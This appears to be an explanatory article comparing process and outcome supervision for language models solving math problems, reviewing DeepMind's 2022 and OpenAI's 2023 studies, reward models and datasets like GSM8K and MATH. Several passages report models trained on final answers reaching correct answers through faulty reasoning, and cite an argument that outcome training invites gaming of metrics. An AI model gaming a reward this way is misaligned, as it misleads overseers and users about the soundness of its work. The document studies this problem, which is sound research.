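# Process and outcome supervision compared: the experiments on mathematical reasoning

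## The question and how it is measured

Large language models solve mathematics problems by writing out a solution step by step and ending with an answer. Outcome supervision means training or grading a model only on whether its final answer is correct, while process supervision means doing so on its individual reasoning steps. Outcome supervision is easy wherever a computer can check the answer. Process supervision provides more information because it shows where a solution went wrong, but a person or another model has to judge every step. Since 2022 researchers have run experiments, mainly in mathematics, to find out how much the extra information helps.

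Writing out the steps improves a model's answers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a language model with 6 billion parameters, training it further on examples of grade-school math problems. The model solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out the steps, and 5.2% when it was trained to give only the answer.

### One problem, three traces

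Take an invented problem. A shop has 4 boxes of 6 pencils. It sells 12 pencils, and a customer then brings 3 of them back. How many pencils does the shop have now? The answer is 15. Researchers call the full written sequence of steps, including the final answer, a trace. A model might produce any of these:

- Correct trace: The shop starts with 4 × 6 = 24 pencils. After the sale it has 24 − 12 = 12. After the return it has 12 + 3 = 15. Answer: 15.
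- Wrong trace: The shop starts with 4 × 6 = 24 pencils. After the sale it has 24 − 12 = 12. The return does not change the stock, so it still has 12. Answer: 12.
- False positive: The shop starts with 4 × 6 = 24 pencils. It sells 12 and then 3 more, which makes 12 + 3 = 15. So the shop has 15 pencils. Answer: 15.

A false positive is a solution whose final answer is correct but whose reasoning contains an error. Here the trace counts the return as a sale and then gives the number sold as the number left. The two mistakes happen to give the correct answer, 15, so anyone who checks only the answer will accept the solution.

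Real models produce such traces. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind's comparison on grade-school problems, includes one. In the problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice on each outing and goes out three times a day, and the model must find how many masks he uses every 2 days. It correctly finds 6 masks a day, then writes that there are "2 days in a day", multiplies 6 by 2 and gets the right answer, 12. The researchers chose this example because its reasoning was bad, so it doesn't show how often the fault occurs.

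### GSM8K and MATH

The experiments repeatedly use two collections of problems. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released the first, GSM8K, in 2021. It contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems, of which later studies use 1,319 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. Hired writers wrote the problems and a worked solution to each in ordinary English. Other workers then solved the problems again, and the team fixed or discarded those on which the answers differed. In a further check on a smaller sample, answers still differed on 1.7% of problems, which the team used as its estimate of the share with serious errors or ambiguities.

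MATH is a harder dataset, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. Its 12,500 problems (7,500 for training, 5,000 for testing) come from American high-school competitions such as the AMC and the AIME, and cover seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. In one of the easier problems, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the question is how many different groups of two he can choose. There are six pairs of different colours and one yellow pair, so the answer is 7. The language models of 2021 solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of the test problems. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, working by hand for an hour, solved 18 of a sample of 20. Later models have scored far higher than those of 2021.

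Both collections suit outcome supervision because a program can check the final answer. GSM8K answers are whole numbers, so the program only has to compare two strings of digits. MATH answers can be fractions, matrices or polynomials. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore put each answer in a marked box and set formatting rules, and their program accepts 0.5 for 1/2 and ignores the order of a polynomial's factors.

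A program cannot check steps the way it checks final answers, because steps are sentences and a solver may take a route that the reference solution does not contain. In the pencil problem, one could reason that the shop has sold 12 − 3 = 9 pencils on balance and so has 24 − 9 = 15 left. A program that matched intermediate results would reject the first step, although it is correct, because the number 9 does not appear in the correct trace above. A program that only recomputed the arithmetic would accept the faulty step about Tyrion's masks, because 6 × 2 is 12. Software can check every line of a proof in a formal language, but the solutions in GSM8K and MATH are ordinary prose.

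Uesato and colleagues therefore paid people to judge the steps, as did Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI's comparison on competition problems. To enlarge their training data, Lightman and colleagues moved 4,500 of the MATH test problems into it and tested on the remaining 500, which they had picked at random. Other researchers now use this subset too, and usually call it MATH-500.

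### Where the supervision enters

An experimenter can supervise the policy, the model that writes the solutions (Lightman and colleagues call it the generator). The simplest way is to train the policy to imitate solutions that people have written. Uesato and colleagues count this as process supervision because every step of the written solution serves as a target. The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the policy writes its own solutions and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Outcome supervision uses a final-answer reward, given only when an automatic check finds the final answer correct, while process supervision rewards individual steps.

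An experimenter can also leave the policy unchanged and supervise a reward model, a separate model that scores solutions. The policy then generates many solutions to the same problem, and the reward model selects one. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from final-answer labels to score a whole solution. A process reward model (PRM) learns from step labels to score each step, and a simple rule combines these scores into one score for the solution.

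A result about using a reward model to select solutions may not hold when the reward model is used to train the policy. In selection, the reward model can only choose among solutions the policy already writes. Reinforcement learning changes what the policy writes, and may push it towards solutions that the reward model overrates. One system can also combine both kinds of supervision. For example, an ORM may score solutions from a policy that was trained to imitate human solutions step by step, and whether to call that system process-supervised or outcome-supervised is a matter of taste. Lightman and colleagues kept a fixed policy at each model scale, did no reinforcement learning and used "supervision" only for the training of the reward model. Uesato and colleagues varied both the policy and the reward model. Many apparent conflicts between studies come from comparing a finding about policies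 with one about reward models.

### How a system picks one solution from several

Suppose a policy writes five solutions to the pencil problem. Three make the same mistake and answer 12. The other two answer 15; one is the correct trace and the other is the false positive. The scores in the table are invented for illustration.

| Solution | Final answer | ORM score | PRM step probabilities | Product of the steps |
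|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wrong | 12 | 0.40 | 0.95, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.26 |
| B, wrong | 12 | 0.35 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.25 | 0.20 |
| C, wrong | 12 | 0.38 | 0.9, 0.85, 0.3 | 0.23 |
| D, correct trace | 15 | 0.70 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.73 |
| E, false positive | 15 | 0.75 | 0.95, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.04 |

Majority voting samples many solutions and takes the most common final answer, without using a reward model. In the table, that answer is 12, which is wrong. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method as self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They reasoned that different correct solutions reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, gives the same rationale and presents the vote as an alternative to a learned verifier, since it doesn't score the reasoning.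 The method fails when a policy keeps making the same mistake, as in the table, but it is still a hard baseline to beat. With 40 samples per problem, Wang and colleagues raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4% without further training.

Best-of-N samples N solutions, keeps the one a reward model scores highest, and checks its final answer. In the table's example, best-of-5 keeps the false positive when it uses the ORM and the correct trace when it uses the PRM. Both solutions give the correct answer, 15, so a grader who sees only final answers records a success for both reward models.

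Uesato and colleagues mostly combined voting with scoring. They added up the reward model's scores for each final answer, chose the answer with the largest total, and returned the highest-scoring solution that reached it. With the PRM products above, the scores for 12 total 0.26 + 0.20 + 0.23 = 0.69 and those for 15 total 0.73 + 0.04 = 0.77, so this method chooses 15 even though more solutions answered 12.

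An ORM can be better at spotting bad reasoning than the table suggests. Its training labels mark false positives as correct solutions, but experiments are needed to find out what the model learns from those labels. Cobbe and colleagues show an example in which their verifier, trained only on final answers, gave a low score to a solution with the right answer and a faulty explanation.

The rule that combines step scores also affects which solution is chosen. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step probabilities to get the PRM's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. Multiplication slightly penalises long solutions. For example, ten steps at 0.95 each give about 0.60, while three steps at 0.85 each give about 0.61. Taking the lowest step score instead would rank the longer solution higher. Lightman and colleagues tried both rules and found only minor differences in accuracy.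 Uesato and colleagues' PRM predicts after each step whether all the steps so far are correct, so each score already covers the earlier steps.

### The work of 2021 and early 2022

The first reward models in this field were trained with outcome supervision. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a policy on GSM8K, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. At test time, the verifier ranked 100 new solutions to each problem, and the system returned the top one. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one. According to figures that Wang and colleagues cite, adding a verifier to the larger model raised its accuracy from 35% to 55%. OpenAI reported that a small sample of children aged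 9 to 12 scored 60% on GSM8K problems.

In the same study, accuracy rose as the verifier ranked more solutions, up to about 400 per problem, and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall to the growing chance of finding a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. They also noted that some solutions would reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning and so be labelled correct in the training data.

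Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used the same kind of label to train the policy. Their model wrote solutions to training problems. When it got a problem wrong, they showed it the correct answer and asked for a solution leading to it. They kept the solutions with correct final answers, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the cycle with the improved model. The final model solved 10.7% of GSM8K problems, compared with 5.8% for the same model trained on answers alone. The comparison shows the value of writing out steps, since neither model's training included judgements of individual steps.

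Zelikman and colleagues describe a weakness in the filter. When they sampled more varied solutions to collect more training data, more of the solutions reached correct answers through incorrect reasoning. Training on these solutions made the model worse, and its written working on addition problems became meaningless.

The general case for supervising steps came from outside mathematics, in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*, which Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought published in April 2022. They argued that process supervision can work on tasks where nobody can observe the outcome in time, such as forecasts over several decades. They also argued that it removes the incentive to game a measure of outcomes, and they expected such gaming to become dangerous as systems grew more capable. They conceded that training a whole system towards a single metric will almost always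 do better on that metric, and that this kind of training had displaced more structured designs in computer vision and language processing. Experiments on GSM8K and MATH can test only part of their argument, because the outcomes in those datasets are known and easy to check.

### Two questions, two error rates

The experiments compare how well each form of supervision produces correct answers and correct reasoning. Uesato and colleagues measured the first by final-answer error, the share of problems whose final answer is wrong. They measured the second by trace error, which is the share of solutions with at least one wrong step among those with a correct final answer. They excluded solutions with wrong answers because these are easy to filter out, and they were concerned with the errors that remain. A tutoring program, for example, can withhold a solution with a wrong answer, but it may still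 show a pupil one that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

Suppose a method answers 850 of 1,000 problems correctly, and raters find a wrong step in 34 of those 850 solutions. Its final-answer error is 15% and its trace error is 4%. The share of problems it solves correctly from beginning to end is 0.85 × 0.96, or 81.6%. Trace error covers only solutions with correct final answers, so when two methods have different final-answer errors, raters judge their reasoning on different sets of problems. A method that answers more of the hard problems correctly may have a higher trace error for that reason alone.

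Final-answer error is also much easier to measure than trace error. A program computes it in moments, while trace error requires people to read solutions line by line. Uesato and colleagues measured both. Lightman and colleagues graded the selected solutions only by their final answers, so their main comparison directly tests only which kind of supervision gives more correct answers.

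## DeepMind's 2022 comparison on grade-school problems

In November 2022 Uesato and colleagues published the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision on problems written in ordinary language. Earlier comparisons had mostly used algorithmic tasks such as sorting numbers, where a program can generate every correct step. On GSM8K the two kinds of supervision produced similar numbers of correct answers, but policies trained only on final answers more often reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning. The size of this difference depends on which versions of the system one compares and how one treats disagreements between the people who checked the reasoning.

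### How the policies learned

Every version starts from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. Uesato and colleagues turned it into a policy in two ways. For few-shot prompting, they placed five solved training problems before each new problem and left the model's parameters unchanged. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they trained the model to reproduce the human-written solutions in GSM8K. They used 7,118 problems for training and held back another 256 for validation. They stopped after slightly more than two passes through the training data, when the model began to predict the validation solutions less well.

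The researchers then trained some of the policies with five rounds of expert iteration, a form of reinforcement learning (RL). In each round, the policy writes many solutions to each training problem, a filter picks out good ones, and the researchers fine-tune a model on those, just as they would on human solutions. This model becomes the policy for the next round. A policy that solves a problem once in 20 attempts can learn from that success and solve similar problems more often afterwards.

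They compared three filters. The invented pencil problem from the previous section, where a correct trace and a false positive both give the answer 15, illustrates the differences:

- Final-answer RL: The policy writes 96 complete solutions, and the filter accepts those with the correct final answer. It accepts the correct trace and the false positive alike. Zelikman and colleagues had used this filter in STaR.
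- ORM-RL: The policy writes 96 complete solutions, and the filter keeps the one that the ORM scores highest. The false positive survives only if the ORM prefers it to every other solution.
- PRM-RL: The policy writes 96 versions of the first step, and the filter keeps the one that the PRM scores highest. The policy then writes 96 versions of the next step, and so on until it gives a final answer or reaches 15 steps. A step that counts the returned pencils as sold should lose to a correct one.

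The procedure also varied with the starting point. When final-answer RL started from the SFT policy, the researchers kept one randomly chosen correct solution per problem and added it to those from earlier rounds. When it started from the few-shot policy, they kept every correct solution but used only the latest round's, because the early solutions contained many reasoning errors they didn't want the policy to imitate. The two sets of runs therefore differed in slightly more than the presence or absence of human solutions. The researchers also chose the best of the five rounds by its final-answer error on the test problems, which probably made the policies trained by reinforcement learning look a little better than they were.

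### How the reward models learned

Both reward models are language models that predict "correct" or "incorrect" after each step of a solution, but they learn from different labels. For the ORM, every step has the same label, which depends on whether the final answer is right. For the PRM, the label after each step depends on whether all the steps so far are right. In the wrong trace for the pencil problem, only the last of the three steps is a mistake, so all three are labeled incorrect for the ORM, but only the last is labeled incorrect for the PRM.

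A program can produce the ORM labels, so the researchers were able to label 96 solutions to each training problem, about 680,000 in all. For the PRM labels, human raters saw the problem, the reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that states something false or that one would have to undo to reach the correct solution. After discarding unreliable ratings, the researchers had labels for 9,856 steps in 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. To focus on difficult cases, they had chosen only problems on which the SFT policy's majority vote was wrong.

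Because 1,560 solutions are few for a model of this size, the researchers made the PRM by training the finished ORM further, gently, on the human labels, rather than starting from scratch. The PRM therefore learned from both final answers and steps. Comparing it with the ORM measures what a small set of human judgements adds to a large set of automatic ones. The comparison does not show how well a PRM would do with step labels alone.

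At test time the policy generated 96 solutions to each problem. Without a reward model, the researchers took a majority vote and then picked a random solution that reached the winning answer. With a reward model, they used the weighted vote described in the previous section.

### Which versions count as process-based

Uesato and colleagues place their systems on a scale from outcome-based to process-based. The few-shot policy with final-answer RL is at the outcome end, because its only human-written reasoning is in the five examples in its prompt. SFT is towards the process end because it trains the model to imitate every written step, whereas an outcome-based equivalent would train it to produce only the answer. Adding a PRM moves a system further towards the process end, while adding an ORM or final-answer RL to an SFT policy produces a mixture of the two approaches.

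Imitating human solutions and learning from human judgements are different kinds of process supervision. A written solution shows the policy one good way to solve a problem, whereas a step label marks a step that a policy took as sound or unsound. The study's main comparison, between SFT and few-shot prompting with final-answer RL, used no human judgements of steps in training; only the PRM was trained on them.

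### Similar numbers of correct answers

The table gives error rates in per cent, with a range for trace error that reflects disagreement between two raters. Raters did not assess the plain few-shot policy's solutions.

| Policy | Selection | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | Majority vote | 41.5 | – |
| Few-shot + final-answer RL | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) |
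| SFT | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) |
| SFT + final-answer RL | Majority vote | 20.2 | 12.1 (4.6–19.6) |
| Few-shot | ORM | 27.8 | – |
| Few-shot + final-answer RL | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) |
| SFT | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) |
| SFT + final-answer RL | ORM | 14.2 | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) |
| SFT | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) |
| Few-shot + ORM-RL | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) |
| SFT + ORM-RL | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) |
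| SFT + PRM-RL | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) |

With majority voting, the few-shot policy with final-answer RL got 23.5% of answers wrong and the SFT policy got 22.3% wrong. When an ORM selected the solutions, the figures were 16.6% and 14.8%. On a test of 1,319 problems, these gaps are 16 and 24 problems. Each percentage has a standard error of about one point, so the small advantage of SFT could be luck.

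The outcome-based policy needed far less human labelling. Uesato and colleagues count one to four tokens (words or pieces of words) per question for a final answer, against hundreds for a written solution. They conclude that outcome supervision is the more efficient choice when only a correct answer is needed. It reduces only human work, since final-answer RL has to generate about 680,000 solutions in every round.

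Reinforcement learning with a reward model gave the lowest final-answer errors. The few-shot policy with ORM-RL reached 13.8%, slightly better than the SFT policy with PRM selection at 14.1%, although it had no human reasoning to learn from beyond the five examples. SFT with ORM-RL had the lowest error, 12.7%, compared with a previous record of 16.8%. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback*, a shorter version of the study for a NeurIPS workshop, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues point out that the earlier record-holder started from a model better suited to mathematics. With few-shot prompting alone, that model had a final-answer error of 23.3%, while theirs had 41.5%.

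Human step labels made little difference to the accuracy of final answers. Using the PRM instead of the ORM to select among the SFT policy's solutions lowered the error from 14.8% to 14.1%, a difference of about nine problems. In reinforcement learning, the PRM did no better than the ORM, with an error of 12.9% against 12.7%. When each policy wrote one solution, always choosing the most likely next token, PRM-RL had a higher error than ORM-RL, 34.4% against 31.2%.

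That last comparison may understate the benefit of the step labels, because PRM-RL also used a different search. It chose the best step each time, while ORM-RL chose among complete solutions. In side experiments, which they checked less carefully, Uesato and colleagues tried choosing step by step at test time too, and the final-answer error rose by about one point with the PRM and three with the ORM. The first author looked at problems that only whole-solution selection had solved. Often a valid next step existed but it was not among the 96 candidates, and in many cases all 96 made the same mistake. Complete solutions varied more, because small differences in the early steps led to different continuations.

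The researchers also tested a cheaper way to label steps, an earlier method that judges steps by matching their intermediate numbers. A verifier trained on these labels had a final-answer error of 15.9%, worse than both the PRM and the ORM.

### Faulty reasoning behind correct answers

To measure trace error, the researchers had two people rate the reasoning in 200 correct-answer solutions from each version. With majority voting, the trace error was 19.8% for the few-shot policy with final-answer RL and 11.4% for SFT. Selecting with a reward model lowered both figures but widened the ratio between them. The few-shot policy with final-answer RL and ORM selection had a trace error of 12.4%, compared with 4.4% for SFT with the ORM and 3.5% for SFT with the PRM. (In their conclusion the researchers print 12.7% and 3.4% for the highest and lowest of these three figures, a discrepancy too small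 to matter.)

The false positive about Tyrion's face masks comes from the few-shot policy with final-answer RL. The model writes that a day contains two days and that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day". Both of its multiplications are correct even though its sentences make no sense. Uesato and colleagues explain that final-answer RL rewards only the answer, so the steps need not make sense to a human reader.

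They also printed five false positives drawn at random from the same policy. In one, Sam wants to sell 120 crates of bread in a week and sells 20, 15, 12 and 18, which makes 65, so he misses his target by 55. The model subtracts the four sales from 120, wrongly gets 65, and treats that as the number of crates sold. It then subtracts 65 from 120 and gets 55, so its two mistakes cancel out. In another, a boat takes on 2 litres of water for every 10 feet that Julia rows, and she rows 80 feet. The model misplaces the decimal point and calculates that the boat has taken on 1.6 litres, but then gives the correct final answer, 16, which contradicts its working.

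Training against the ORM removed much of the measured difference. When the researchers replaced final-answer RL with ORM-RL for the few-shot policy, the trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They concluded that a low trace error requires either process-based feedback or a reward model that imitates it.

### How firm the difference in reasoning is

The lower end of each range in the table is the percentage of solutions in which both raters found an error, and the upper end is the percentage in which at least one did. The reported trace error is the average of the two raters' rates, which is always the midpoint of the range. For the few-shot policy with final-answer RL and majority voting, both raters found an error in 7.9% of the solutions, and only one did in a further 23.8%.

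The contrast is much smaller when only errors that both raters agreed on are counted. With ORM selection, the few-shot policy with final-answer RL then has a trace error of 2.1% and the SFT policy 0.6%, or about four solutions and one solution per sample of 200. The apparent benefit of ORM-RL disappears, since the few-shot policy trained that way has a trace error of 2.6% by this count. The fall from 12.4% to 5.5% comes entirely from solutions on which the raters disagreed.

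The difference may still be real, because mistakes in a solution with the right answer can be subtle, and one rater may catch what the other misses. But a strict rater may also penalise clumsy writing. In one of the five randomly drawn examples, a problem about the number of fish two people caught, a rater marked the solution wrong because of a blank step before the final answer, though the researchers considered its reasoning correct. Final-answer RL does not discourage odd wording or layout, so penalties for these could account for part of the gap.

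Uesato and colleagues also tested a system that complicates their main finding. They trained the SFT policy with final-answer RL and selected solutions with the ORM. Nobody judged individual steps for this system. The system's trace error was 3.7%, close to the 3.5% of SFT with PRM selection.

All five systems that combine an SFT policy with a reward model have trace errors between 3.4% and 4.4%, or about seven to nine solutions in 200. They differ in whether they use reinforcement learning and whether the reward model learned from step labels, but the sample is too small to show whether either affects trace error. The few-shot policy with final-answer RL and ORM selection has more than three times the trace error of the 3.7% system, and differs from it mainly in having no human solutions to imitate at the outset. The benefit of process supervision in this study therefore came mostly from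 imitating written solutions. The study provides very weak evidence that human judgements of steps improve reasoning further.

SFT with ORM-RL achieved the best figures in the study's abstract, a trace error of 3.4% and a final-answer error of 12.7%. It learned from human solutions and automatic checks of final answers, without any human step labels. The abstract compares its trace error with the 14.0% that other researchers had reported for a different and much larger model.

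With majority voting, adding final-answer RL to an SFT policy lowered the final-answer error from 22.3% to 20.2% but raised the trace error from 11.4% to 12.1%. Uesato and colleagues take this as a sign that outcome training can lead a model to produce correct answers for incorrect reasons. The rise in trace error amounts to one or two solutions, though, and they note that it is not statistically significant.

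### An outcome reward model that judged steps

The researchers compared the ORM's predictions with human step labels and final-answer labels on 913 steps from 162 solutions. The predictions matched the human labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels, which the ORM was trained on, 77% of the time.

Part of this follows from the ORM having to score each step without access to later ones. After the first step of the wrong pencil trace, the shop has 24 pencils, which is correct. The ORM's training label for that step is still "incorrect" because of a mistake two steps later. If the ORM gives the step a high score, that score matches the human label but not the training label.

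Checking only the last step avoids this difficulty, because the ORM then has the whole solution as input. At that step, the two labels differ only for false positives, which are solutions that reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning. The ORM's predictions still agreed more with the human labels, so it had learned to give lower scores to some false positives, even though its training data labelled such solutions as correct.

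Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally and comparing it with the one given. Selection by the ORM also cut the SFT policy's trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. Trace error covers only solutions with correct answers, so an ORM that checked only the answer could not have done this. The same idea may explain why ORM-RL beat final-answer RL, even though the ORM predicts imperfectly whether the answer is correct. The ORM may reject some of the solutions that reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, all of which a final-answer check accepts.

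"Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback" warns that the effect may be specific to its domain. The effect may depend on how much the written steps help the model find the answer, and on how rarely wrong steps lead to a right answer in mathematics.

Later experiments support the warning. Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *GLoRe*, trained ORMs from Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They describe an ORM's score after step *i* as an estimate of

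P(correct final answer | problem, steps 1 to *i*, policy).

The score depends on the policy that wrote the training solutions. If that policy usually fails at division, the ORM gives a division problem a low score even before the solution contains a mistake. Havrilla and colleagues found that ORMs often scored valid steps too low for this reason. A stronger policy fails less often after a sound start, so its ORM should resemble a PRM more closely.

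On GSM8K, the ORMs trained by Havrilla and colleagues classified 73% to 74% of steps correctly, compared with 82% to 85% of final answers. On SVAMP, a set of easier word problems that mostly need no more than three steps, the larger ORM scored 85% on steps and 82% on final answers, and the smaller one scored 77% and 75%. These figures do not directly contradict the 2022 result, because Uesato and colleagues compared one set of predictions with two sets of labels, while Havrilla and colleagues scored step predictions and final predictions separately. Havrilla and colleagues also computed their step labels, counting a step as correct if any of eight attempts to finish the solution from there succeeded. But their results suggest that ORMs judge individual steps less accurately when the problems are hard for the policy. Model size alone did not improve step accuracy on GSM8K, where the larger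 ORM did slightly worse than the smaller one.

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, turned the accidental effect into a training method. Their reward model writes out a check of the solution, labels each step, and then predicts whether the solution is correct. Only the final prediction is rewarded in training. They tested the method on ProcessBench, a benchmark that requires a model to find the first wrong step in a solution or declare the solution free of errors. Training on about 3,200 solutions labelled by outcome raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. A comparable process reward model trained on human step labels scored 56.5, though it was built on a different base model.

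Their analysis gives the domain warning a precise form. Let Z be the written check, Y the true correctness of each step, D the true correctness of the solution, and R what the model has computed before it starts writing. If the model's final prediction is wrong with probability P<sub>e</sub>, then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H<sub>b</sub>(P<sub>e</sub>) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side is the information about the steps that the check must contain. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about whether the solution is right before the check, H<sub>b</sub>(P<sub>e</sub>) is a penalty for wrong predictions, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty that would remain after learning which steps were right. Suppose the solution is equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the model's prediction is wrong 10% of the time, which is a penalty of 0.47 bits. If knowing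 the steps would leave only 0.1 bits of uncertainty, the check must contain at least 0.43 bits of information about them. If it would leave 0.6 bits, the bound is negative and doesn't guarantee that the check contains any information about the steps.

In mathematics, the steps nearly determine whether the answer is right. This is less true when an AI agent searches the web or uses software, because the agent may fail by omitting an action or gathering too little evidence, even if no step is visibly wrong. When Fan and colleagues applied their method to such tasks, accuracy at finding the first error rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 points, although the benchmark and the measure also differed.

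Their mechanism needs a model that reasons in writing, which the 2022 ORM did not do. When Fan and colleagues trained a model to output its labels without a written check, its ProcessBench score rose by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 with the check. They also tested two older methods that derive step scores from final-answer labels without written reasoning. Using 197,000 solutions, these methods scored 57 and 64 on the GSM8K part of the benchmark but only 30 and 34 on the olympiad part, which fits the view that the effect weakens as problems get harder. Even with written checks, one model's judgement of steps peaked early and then got worse while its predictions about whole solutions kept improving.

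### Declining to answer

Uesato and colleagues also used the reward model's scores to determine when the system should give no answer. The system skipped the problems whose selected solutions scored lowest. For SFT with PRM selection, skipping 30% of the problems reduced the final-answer error from 14.1% to 2.7%, and skipping half reduced it to 1.5%.

The system originally answered about 186 of the 1,319 problems wrongly. When it skipped 396 problems, it answered about 25 of the remaining 923 wrongly. Skipping avoided about 161 errors but also withheld about 235 correct answers, a trade that might suit a tutoring program.

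Skipping 30% of the problems cut the error to about a fifth of its original level for the SFT policy, with either the ORM or the PRM scoring, and to about a third for the few-shot policy with final-answer RL. Here too, the human solutions made a visible difference, unlike the human step labels. The researchers suggest that a reward model estimates its confidence more accurately when sound steps and correct answers go together, but they did not test this.

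### Transfer to harder problems

Finally, Uesato and colleagues tested their GSM8K systems on pre-algebra problems from the MATH dataset without training them further. They left out problems with diagrams, which reduced the set from 871 to 633, and converted most of the mathematical notation to plain text.

All the systems did poorly, with final-answer errors between 63% and 68%. With majority voting, the few-shot policy with final-answer RL had an error of 65.7%, and SFT had 67.6%. Adding final-answer RL to the SFT policy lowered its error to 63.3%, and adding ORM-RL lowered it to 63.2%. The test had 633 problems, so each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points. The researchers saw no trend by type of supervision.

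The reward models helped much less on the pre-algebra problems than on GSM8K, where selection by the PRM had lowered the SFT policy's error from 22.3% to 14.1%. The PRM had been trained on human judgements of about 1,500 grade-school solutions, and on these somewhat harder problems its error was 67.7%, compared with 67.6% for a plain majority vote and 65.4% for the ORM. The researchers reported only final-answer errors for this test, so it is unclear whether the differences in reasoning would carry over.

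## OpenAI's 2023 comparison on competition problems

In May 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published a comparison in which process supervision clearly outperformed outcome supervision. They used one language model to generate up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH dataset, then ranked the solutions with reward models. The solution ranked highest by the process-supervised reward model (PRM) had the correct final answer on 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome-supervised reward model (ORM).

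OpenAI kept the policy fixed rather than training it with reinforcement learning, so the result shows which kind of label produces a better model for judging finished solutions, but not which would produce a better model for solving problems.

The design follows that of Uesato and colleagues, but with a stronger language model, harder problems, and human labels for about 800,000 steps instead of about 10,000. In the large-scale part of the study, the researchers built the best PRM and the best ORM they could from GPT-4, even though this meant training the two on different solutions. In the small-scale part, they used models similar in design to GPT-4 but pretrained with about 200 times less computation, and trained every reward model on the same solutions.

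### The policy

The large models all started from the base version of GPT-4, which was trained only to predict the next token. The researchers first trained it further on MathMix, their own collection of about 1.5 billion tokens of math problems, discussions and related text.

Lightman and colleagues then needed solutions that divide cleanly into steps. They prompted the model with a few examples, had it solve MATH training problems, and fine-tuned it for a single pass on the solutions with correct final answers. The resulting policy put each step on its own line. Because this filter, which Zelikman and colleagues also used in STaR, selects solutions by their final answers, the policy received a little outcome-based training. Lightman and colleagues meant this training to teach the format rather than any new skill, and it could not favour either reward model because both ranked solutions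 from the same policy.

### How people labelled the steps

Human labellers read the policy's solutions and marked each step positive, neutral or negative. The researchers told them to mark a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable in its context and free of computations that are hard to check, and positive if it also made progress towards the solution. All other steps were negative. The labels therefore reflect more than correctness, since a true statement that skips a difficult calculation could be marked negative. Labellers could also use the neutral label for doubtful cases, such as a valid step that is a poor idea, so that the researchers could decide later how to treat them.

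One problem in the published dataset, PRM800K, is to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The first step of one solution restates the task, and the labeller marked it neutral. The third step wrongly states that 200,000 equals 2<sup>5</sup> × 10<sup>4</sup>, which is 320,000, and the labeller marked it negative. The labeller did not have to judge the dozen steps that follow, which carry the mistake through to a final answer of 320,000 instead of 40,000.

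Lightman and colleagues deliberately labeled steps only up to the first error. For a correct solution, step labels and a label on the whole solution give the same information, that every step is right. For an incorrect solution, both show that there is a mistake, but the step labels also show where the first one is. Labeling later steps would have given process supervision a further advantage and made the comparison harder to interpret.

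The rule also keeps the human effort similar for process and outcome supervision in fields where no program can check the answer, because a person judging whether a solution is correct must look for its first mistake anyway. This argument does not apply to MATH, but the researchers expected it to matter on more complex tasks. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk to OpenAI's forum, Lightman (2023) was asked about mathematical proofs and replied that the method suits them because it needs no final answer to check.

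Labellers saw the correct final answer to each problem but no reference solution. The researchers thought that knowing the answer would help labellers notice their own misunderstandings, but that a reference solution might bias them towards one route. The step labels therefore included some information about outcomes, because a labeller who saw that a solution's answer was wrong knew that the solution must contain an error.

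### Choosing convincing wrong answers

In a short first phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, labellers rated several alternatives for each step and could write their own if all of them were bad. The process was slow, and many alternatives were repetitive. Some solutions also made many reasonable remarks in a row without getting closer to an answer.

For the remaining 95%, the policy generated complete solutions in advance. In each of ten rounds, the researchers scored solutions with their best PRM so far, sent labellers the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers, and then retrained the PRM. This is a form of active learning, in which a model's current weaknesses determine which examples people label next.

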